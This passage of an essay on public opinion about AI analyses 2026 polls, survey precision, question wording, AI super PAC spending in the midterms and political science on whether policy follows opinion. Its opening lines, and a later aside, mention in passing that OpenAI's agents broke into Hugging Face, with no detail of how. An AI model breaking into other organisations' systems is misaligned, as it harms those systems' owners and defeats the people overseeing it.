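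The drop then stopped, at least on the first question. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked again in September 2026, 53 percent expected more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the warnings of extinction had filled the news. But the question was about daily life, and someone might fear rogue AI agents while finding a chatbot useful for writing emails.

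Annenberg found a similar mixture. Between its spring and summer surveys, the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed, going from 42 to 39 percent, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent.

Throughout 2026, majorities of roughly the same size said AI was advancing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) reported 71 percent in early May. YouGov uses a volunteer panel and its own question wording, so the apparent rise and fall between February and September probably means little.

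### Which harms people expect

Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, with 69 percent expecting a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one. Children's safety online was next (61 percent negative), followed by jobs (58 percent) and the accuracy of news (51 percent). Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 percent to 16. Annenberg asked about seven of the areas in spring and six in summer, so small differences in the order don't mean much.

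The list did not include human extinction. A Quinnipiac poll in September came closer to asking about it. In that poll, 52 percent said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. This agrees with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk ranked last.

Most people say it is important to prevent loss of control over AI when pollsters don't make them choose between issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, though hardly anyone would oppose either goal.

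### How precise a survey is

Even a well-run survey only estimates what the public thinks, because a different random sample would have given slightly different answers. The spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center makes a good worked example. It questioned 1,330 people. If they were a simple random sample and half of them gave a particular answer, the standard error, which measures how much results typically vary from one sample to the next, would be

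√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,330) = 0.0137, or 1.37 percentage points.

About 95 in 100 such samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin of error would be 2.7 points either way.

Real samples are less precise than simple random samples of the same size. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so pollsters give those groups' answers more weight. One young man without a degree might count as two people, and a retired teacher as half a person. The result then depends more on a few people's answers. The *design effect* measures the resulting loss of precision. Annenberg's was 1.68, so its 1,330 respondents gave about as much precision as a simple random sample of 790. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.68, or about 1.3, which raises it from 2.7 points to 3.5.

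Changes between surveys are even less certain than the results of a single survey, because both surveys have sampling error. The share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points between spring and summer. The margin of error on that change was 4.7 points, so opinion may not have moved at all. The 12-point rise in opposition to data centres was far too large to be due to chance.

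Poll results for small groups are especially uncertain. Annenberg first reported that 72 percent of independents thought the government had done too little, but only 115 of its respondents were independents, which implies a margin of error of about 11 points. In August it republished results from the same spring responses, using a different method to assign people to parties. That method raised the number of independents to 162 and lowered the share who thought the government had done too little to 61 percent.

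### How the question changes the answer

A margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. The choice of question can move a result much further.

In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. Annenberg's survey from the same weeks found 49 percent opposed and 21 percent in support. The results probably differ mainly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed data centres, and 30 percent did. Many of the people who told Quinnipiac they were opposed may therefore not have felt strongly.

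A Politico poll found more support than opposition for a data centre, by 37 percent to 28. But support fell to 23 percent if the data centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Either the first or the last figure alone would give a misleading picture of public opinion.

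Questions about extinction produce an even wider range. In September, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reasonably takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but "could potentially" includes remote risks, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely, such as a plane crash. YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, but its question didn't specify AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, though very few of them ranked AI among their top issues.

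A campaigner could therefore cite polls to say either that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI or that three-quarters don't expect it.

### Rival polls on a California bill

The clearest case of pollsters getting the answers their sponsors wanted comes from 2024, when California was considering Senate Bill 1047. The bill addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and Governor Newsom later vetoed it.

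In a July poll, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Californians that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to run safety tests and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Of those polled, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it.

The California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbied against the bill, described it very differently in its poll. It told people that the bill would create a new regulatory agency, that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. In this poll, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it.

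The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two, because the bill was aimed at companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model, and few small start-ups can spend that much. The AI Policy Institute's question wasn't neutral either, because it described the bill's purpose and left out its costs, and few people will object to appropriate precautions against a catastrophe. The 31-point gap in support suggests that many Californians knew nothing about the bill except what the pollster had just told them.

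### Does it matter who pays for a poll?

On broad questions about AI, advocacy groups and independent pollsters get similar results. *New Polling* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 81 percent of voters in states with close Senate races preferred "guardrails" on AI to no regulation. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, an independent pollster, 91 percent of Americans thought guardrails were important. The institute also found that 55 percent of the voters it polled were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, while 19 percent were more excited. Pew found a wider gap, with 52 percent more concerned and 9 percent more excited.

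The sponsor matters more when a poll asks about a particular remedy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, reported that 64 percent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Quinnipiac gave people four options in September 2026, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. Many who backed the institute's pause would presumably have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

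The Future of Life Institute's figure appears in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), in which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen lists dozens of polls. Public Citizen concludes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The list doesn't support this conclusion, because most of the polls show support for rules, and people usually want rules for things they expect to keep using, such as cars.

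One result on the list is more persuasive because of its sponsor. Gallup ran a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. In that poll, 80 percent of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly.

### Opinions formed on the spot

People tend to answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In a 1978 experiment, George Bishop and his colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about the Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion on it. Some AI polls probably also include answers from people who have no real opinion. In March 2026, more than half of Americans told Quinnipiac that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI.

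Annenberg's surveys can be used to check whether people were making up their answers, because 93 percent of those questioned in spring answered again in summer. If they had been, their spring and summer answers would have been only weakly related. A correlation between the two is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer gives no clue to the second. It was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People's opinions about AI were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, though some changes in those reports will reflect people who really did start or stop using AI between the surveys.

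So most people seem to have a general attitude to AI, but they are less sure about the details. Only 1 percent didn't say whether the government had done too much or too little about AI, but 33 percent couldn't say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Part of that difference may come from how Annenberg presented the "not sure" option.

Concern about AI doesn't seem to come from ignorance. Half of the people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But people tend to overrate their own knowledge, so some of those who claimed to know a great deal may know less than they think.

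Opinions could also change if the political parties take opposing sides, because many voters follow their party on unfamiliar subjects. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). The parties differed least on AI regulation, where 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought she would have, a gap of 65 points. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. Annenberg suggests that AI is too new for partisan lines to have formed. But the gap was only 66 points on prescription drug prices, which politicians have argued about for decades.

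Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. That same month, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would overtake the United States. If he campaigned hard on this, Republican support for a slowdown might well shrink.

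### Surveys that give people both sides first

Pollsters can reduce uninformed answers by informing people before asking them. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did this with 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and then the strongest arguments for and against it, which experts on both sides had checked.

Most people found each argument convincing, whether it was for or against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring or health care. The figure was between 77 and 84 percent for the arguments in favor of regulation, and between 59 and 69 percent for the arguments against it, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation. At least a third of people must therefore have been convinced by arguments on both sides.

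A large majority of them then favoured regulation. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79 percent wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them, compared with 81 percent in a similar survey in March 2024. Support for regular audits was also steady, at 77 and then 78 percent.

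These results make it unlikely that people support regulation only because they have never heard the case against it. But the survey drew on volunteer panels, and reading one balanced page is very different from living through a campaign in which one side can afford far more advertising. The Chamber of Commerce's poll is a better guide to what happens when people hear only the case against regulation.

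Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists in Sweden, studied the trade-offs people would make in regulating AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents read a short account of AI's benefits and risks, then chose between two hypothetical plans for regulating it. Each plan put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices, a design called a *conjoint experiment*.

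Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report that people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put safety before innovation. That priority mattered about four times as much as who was in charge or whether the plan was international. The preference was clear but not overwhelming, with people choosing safety-first plans about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first plans about 44 percent. Polls that ask only about safety, and find eight or nine in ten people in favour, make the public seem more single-minded about safety than it is.

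### Differences between countries

Americans are gloomier about AI than people in many other countries. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup found something similar and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to be more afraid of what it would do.

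Two differences may help explain the paradox. Someone with a comfortable office job has more to lose from AI than someone in a village without a doctor who hopes it will provide medical advice. The samples also differ, because online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the population.

People can be excited about AI and still support regulating it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in all seven countries agreed on average that AI requires regulation, and China was among the countries where they agreed most strongly. But the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

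British opinion looks much like American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which both study AI and data, surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Laws and regulation would make 72 percent of them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent about two years earlier, and 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. British protesters can fairly cite this as support for a strong regulator. It is weaker evidence of support for a pause, because the question was about withdrawing a dangerous product, not about halting the development of new models.

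### Slowing down, regulating and pausing

Quinnipiac's four-option question is the best available evidence on what Americans mean when they say AI is moving too fast. 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, but fewer than half of that group wanted companies to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded, from a poll the same month, that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

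Even the 30 percent who chose to stop may not all want what PauseAI wants. Stopping "until their safety can be evaluated" could mean a few weeks of tests or a halt of decades. The question was also about American companies, while PauseAI wants a treaty that binds everyone. Support for a treaty could be lower than 30 percent, or it could be higher, since some people who chose a slowdown might accept a full stop if China stopped too.

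Support for regulation is even weaker evidence. In September, 86 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. But a company could meet those standards and keep building. Many Americans seem to want both safety and progress. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer say the same about competing with China.

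Many people also doubt that the government can manage AI well. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. A poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. A pause would require voters to trust governments with more power over AI than any government has now.

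An international pause would also need the United States and China, the two countries where Lundgren and Tallberg found no preference for international rules. Americans had no clear preference either way, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and war, so people might feel differently about a treaty to prevent extinction. Across the seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's decisions most obviously endanger another.

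## Whether AI decides votes

To judge how her actions on AI will affect her chances at the next election, a politician needs to know how many people would vote differently because of them, and in which direction. She learns little about this from reading that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast.

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 65 percent want stricter rules for AI, 10 percent oppose them, and the rest have no view. Most supporters pick candidates for other reasons, so only 1 in 100 supporters would change their vote over the rules. Some opponents expect jobs from a planned data centre, and 1 in 5 opponents would change their vote.

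| Illustrative group | Voters | Would change their vote over AI | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want stricter rules | 65,000 | 1% | 650 |
| Oppose stricter rules | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| No view | 25,000 | 0% | 0 |

A politician who supports the rules gains 650 votes and loses 2,000, although the public agrees with her by more than six to one. She would still lose more votes than she gained if she won over everyone without a view, because 1 percent of 90,000 supporters is only 900 votes. But if 4 percent of the original majority changed their vote over the issue, she would gain 2,600. This is the argument for PauseAI UK's plan to organise people who are already worried. Protesters could also be the committed minority themselves.

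### How much AI matters to voters

The oldest measure of salience is Gallup's open-ended question asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. Respondents can give more than one answer. In July 2026, 28 percent of 1,200 adults named an economic problem, 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, and 12 percent named immigration, according to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026). Less than 0.5 percent gave an answer in Gallup's category "advancement of computers/technology", which had not risen above 1 percent in any month of the year.

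Gallup has no separate category for AI, so if someone who fears automation answers "jobs", Gallup would probably count that under unemployment. The July survey also came before the extinction warnings of September.

A low score on this question doesn't prove that an issue has no effect on votes. In the same survey, 1 percent named abortion and less than 0.5 percent named guns, yet few American politicians would feel safe ignoring gun owners or opponents of abortion. Someone may never mention guns to Gallup but still vote against any candidate who wants to restrict them.

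The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 midterm voters in all 50 states (PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). About four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026)). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including healthcare, immigration, the war with Iran and AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AI also came well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey.

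Pollsters can instead ask how important each issue is, which lets people rate every issue as important. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote, while 73 percent said the same of the future of democracy and 68 percent of healthcare.

The same Pew survey included a question closer to the invented district, because it was about politicians rather than technology. The survey found that 61 percent of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8 percent liked them. Even among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked such officials and 14 percent liked them. The question didn't measure how many would vote against an official they otherwise liked for supporting a data centre.

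A stricter test requires people to give up something else they want in a candidate. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Borwein and others, which found that candidates' promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was jobs moving abroad.

Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters either. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent named AI or data centres.

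### What candidates talked about

By late summer many candidates were talking about data centres. Campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to an NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). One in Texas opened with someone asking a chatbot, "Why is my electric bill going up?" Another, in Ohio, blamed a Republican senator for the spread of data centres and called them "a total scam", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

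A Washington Post study found that online posts by candidates from both parties went from mostly positive about data centres in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. Brookings, which describes the study in *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), lists complaints about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs. It thinks the issue caught on partly because people connect data centres with their bills.

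If so, AI reached voters mainly as part of the cost of living, which was already their main concern. This makes its influence hard to measure, because a voter who is angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill may tell a pollster that her top issue is inflation. It also means that the AI issues in these campaigns were quite different from PauseAI's, since a candidate can promise cheaper electricity without having a view on superintelligence.

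### What the super PACs got for their money

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it goes to elections.

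The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

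Leading the Future could tell other politicians that it had helped to defeat a man who regulated AI. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry spent $8.1 million without electing an obvious ally. The result is equally awkward for Public First, which outspent its rival by nearly two to one and lost. The race provides little evidence about whether voters care about AI safety, since those who do could have chosen either man.

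After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". They may also have thought that spending on safe seats was a cheap way to gain allies, since the candidates would win anyway and might be grateful.

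That strategy makes a super PAC's win rate nearly meaningless. The best example is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's main spokesman, according to Obsolete. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. In 2024 Fairshake had taken credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown won in 2026, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

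The AI networks also lost the close general election race on which they spent the most. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that usually elects Republicans. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

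Some accounts of the AI industry's defeat rely on figures that are mostly about crypto. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted 12 competitive races with results by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine. But about two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto. The super PACs' advertisements also often gave viewers little reason to think about AI, so the results don't show what voters thought of it.

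### Whether AI changed the result

Democrats won control of Congress in 2026, and some journalists partly credited the backlash against AI. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. Goldman (2025) made a similar claim in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* about the 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia.

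The exit polls give this some support. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), although other issues mattered more. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having one in their community, and most of those opposed voted for Democrats.

However, Democrats were more hostile to data centres to begin with. In the Pew survey, 75 percent of Democratic voters disliked officials who supported data centres, compared with 44 percent of Republican voters. Opponents of data centres would therefore have leaned Democratic even if nobody had changed their vote over the issue. It is also easy to call an issue a major factor, because people can say that about as many issues as they like.

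Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some may have had a Republican candidate who opposed data centres too. For the others, opposition to data centres evidently mattered less than party.

A simpler explanation for the results is that Republicans were unpopular. A month before the election, Donald Trump's approval rating was 30 percent and Democrats led by eight points. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that economic issues had hurt the president's party. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First wanted more regulation, so if voters had been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry, the Republicans it backed should have done better. Their losses suggest that being a Republican was the main problem.

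None of this rules out an effect of a point or two, which would be enough to decide a close seat. A better test would be to interview the same people before and after the campaign, or to compare similar districts with and without a planned data centre. Such studies take time, and none seems to have appeared in the month after the election. Local ballot measures on election day show that people will vote against data centres when they can do so without voting against their party.

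### The demand that parties left unmet

If most people want the government to act on AI, it is strange that parties took so long to offer them anything. When Battiston and colleagues studied this puzzle, AI and automation barely featured in parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe or the United States. They ran a preregistered survey experiment between 10 October and 4 November 2024 with 11,418 people, split about equally between Germany, Italy and the United States.

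In the control group, 64 percent thought that politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Only 24 percent correctly chose prediction from three explanations of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, despite the offer of a small payment for a right answer. Random guessing would have produced 33 percent, so many people must have had the wrong idea about how chatbots work, rather than no idea.

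To measure whether people would act, the researchers then set up three petitions on Change.org: one for promoting the technology, one for protecting workers from it, and one combining both aims. In the control group, 45 percent said they were willing to sign one. Across the whole sample, about 43 percent said so and about 3 percent actually signed. Some of this drop may be because the link appeared only on the final screen, when people were probably keen to finish. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

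Battiston and colleagues calculate that three percent would amount to 6.8 million signatures if the whole American population behaved the same way, so it isn't necessarily a failure. But a campaign would first have to show everyone the link.

The experiment tested whether a politician could increase this demand by talking about AI. Before answering the questions about policy, some participants read a statement by an invented politician, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about jobs. They had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The table shows the change compared with people who read no statement.

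| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No detectable change |

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is too broad, because the pessimistic statement, the closest to what protesters say, did not reduce it. The result is still discouraging for protesters. The warning about jobs persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it did not make more people willing to sign anything. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

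The study suggests several reasons for the parties' silence. Nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run, so a party can't tell which voters to court. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs, which doesn't help a populist party looking for an issue that divides the public. I would add that a party gains little from a demand that few people vote on, as in the invented district. The study was about work, so warnings of extinction might have had a different effect.

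Since then, the silence has ended on data centres but only partly on AI itself. In July 2026, 51 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September poll by the New York Times and Siena in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. That small lead did not prevent Republican losses in November, which is further evidence that few people based their vote on AI.

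Americans still want action on AI, and their demands have become more specific. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) gave 1,000 American adults a list of policies and let them tick as many as they liked. Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. The most popular choice, at 39.9 percent, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money out to all Americans, followed by free retraining at 37.3 percent. A ban on the use of AI, which goes further than PauseAI's treaty, drew 17.7 percent. Ticking a box takes even less commitment than promising to sign a petition, so many who chose the ban may not vote on it, though they would be a large bloc if they all did.

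## How lawmakers respond to opinion and protest

Few Americans seem to have chosen a candidate because of AI in November 2026, but lawmakers may still act on public opinion. A politician who wants to keep her seat has reason to please voters before they are angry enough to vote against her. Political scientists have studied for decades how often governments do what the public wants, and they still disagree about why governments do it.

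### Whether policy follows opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, took questions that US pollsters asked more than once between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy moved the same way after opinion changed. It usually did, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

This could happen because lawmakers follow voters, but there are other explanations. A president might persuade the public to support a law he already wanted, or an event might alarm voters and lawmakers at the same time, as the break-in at Hugging Face could have done. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, a set of anonymous study notes, points out that a president campaigns for a law before signing it, so opinion can move before policy even when the president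 is leading the public.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure salience. According to the same notes, Page and Shapiro counted an issue as more salient if fewer people answered "don't know". AI regulation is highly salient by that measure, because almost everyone Annenberg surveyed had a view on whether the government had done enough, but very few people name it when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. Gallup's question is probably the better guide for a politician, because people who give a view when asked about an issue may never think about it again.

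In a 2003 review of research from major journals, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect. The effect was stronger on issues the public considered important, and it remained when researchers accounted for lobby groups, parties and elites. Burstein warned against generalising too far, because pollsters rarely ask about obscure issues, where opinion probably matters least.

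A government can respond to opinion and still not do what most people want. Suppose 60 percent of people in one state and 75 percent in another support a law, and only the second state passes it. Policy has followed opinion, but most people in the first state didn't get the law they wanted. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied both responsiveness and agreement with the majority for 39 policies across the 50 US states. Few polls are large enough to measure opinion in a small state like Wyoming, so Lax and Phillips used national polls to estimate what different kinds of people thought and census data to count how many of each lived in every state. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

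Sixty-four percent of Americans think AI development is too fast. This makes a law to slow it more likely, but majorities of that size often fail to get the policies they want.

### Whose opinion counts

In 2014, Benjamin Page reached a much gloomier conclusion with Martin Gilens. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle and high incomes, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Changes favoured by four in five affluent people happened about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for changes favoured by one in five. After Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's view made almost no difference.

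Critics doubt that the data can support this conclusion, which would mean that PauseAI is wasting its time on the general public. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) points out that the wealthy and the average citizen mostly want the same policies, so policy outcomes reveal little about which group lawmakers follow.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked at how often the rich and the middle class got their way. According to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), they found that the two groups agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and that when they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often. Gilens objects that such counts overlook the bias towards leaving things as they are. Most proposals fail, so people who oppose a change usually get what they want even if nobody listened to them.

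Gilens accepts that average citizens often get the policies they want. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens, 2015) quotes him and Page calling these citizens "more or less coincident beneficiaries". Getting policies this way is worth less than having real influence, because it lasts only as long as richer people happen to agree.

The newest criticism is that Gilens, in his earlier work, separated the two groups by looking only at proposals where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this can produce *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Four invented proposals illustrate the problem.

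| Invented proposal | Low earners in favour | High earners in favour | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 35% |

High earners support proposals A and B more than low earners do, and the reverse is true of C and D. B has 20 points more support than A in both groups, and its chance of becoming law is 10 points higher. D has the same advantages over C. So within each pair, policy follows both groups equally well. But a trend line through all four proposals is flat for low earners and slopes upwards for high earners. A researcher who combined the pairs would conclude that lawmakers listen only to high earners.

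Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. The same method implies that American policymakers ignored women, Democrats and independents, which is hard to believe. However, correcting the error doesn't prove that lawmakers listen to the poor. When Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the corrected method still found that the government responded to low earners. The two groups' views are so similar that the data cannot show which group influences policy.

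They are more useful for comparing the public as a whole with lobby groups, whose positions differ more from the public's. Enns found that policy followed both, and that the public's views mattered at least as much as those of business groups.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this changes much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), he pointed out that proposals still pass more often when high earners like them more than low earners do. Enns replied that this isn't always an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of high earners and 6 percent of low earners supported a cut to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Most high earners didn't support the cut, so a better chance of passing it would not have been an advantage to them.

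Gelman and Enns agree that the data leave out the truly rich. Gilens's "affluent" family earned about $155,000 a year in 2022 dollars, which two California schoolteachers might earn together. The people who gave Leading the Future its $125 million are much richer. These studies therefore give protesters some reason to think that public opinion matters, but they don't show how much it matters when a few billionaires oppose it.

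### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business tends to win on issues few voters care about. His 2011 book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, examined how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers, in which someone buys a company against its managers' wishes. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. Few voters cared about takeover law, and managers understood it better than almost anyone else, so politicians and journalists tended to defer to them. Informal committees full of business people often worked out the details.

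Culpepper calls this *quiet politics*. Business loses much of its advantage when voters start to care about an issue, because politicians can then gain votes by opposing business and journalists have a reason to learn the subject. Managers found it harder to get their way on executive pay, which voters can understand and resent without knowing company law.

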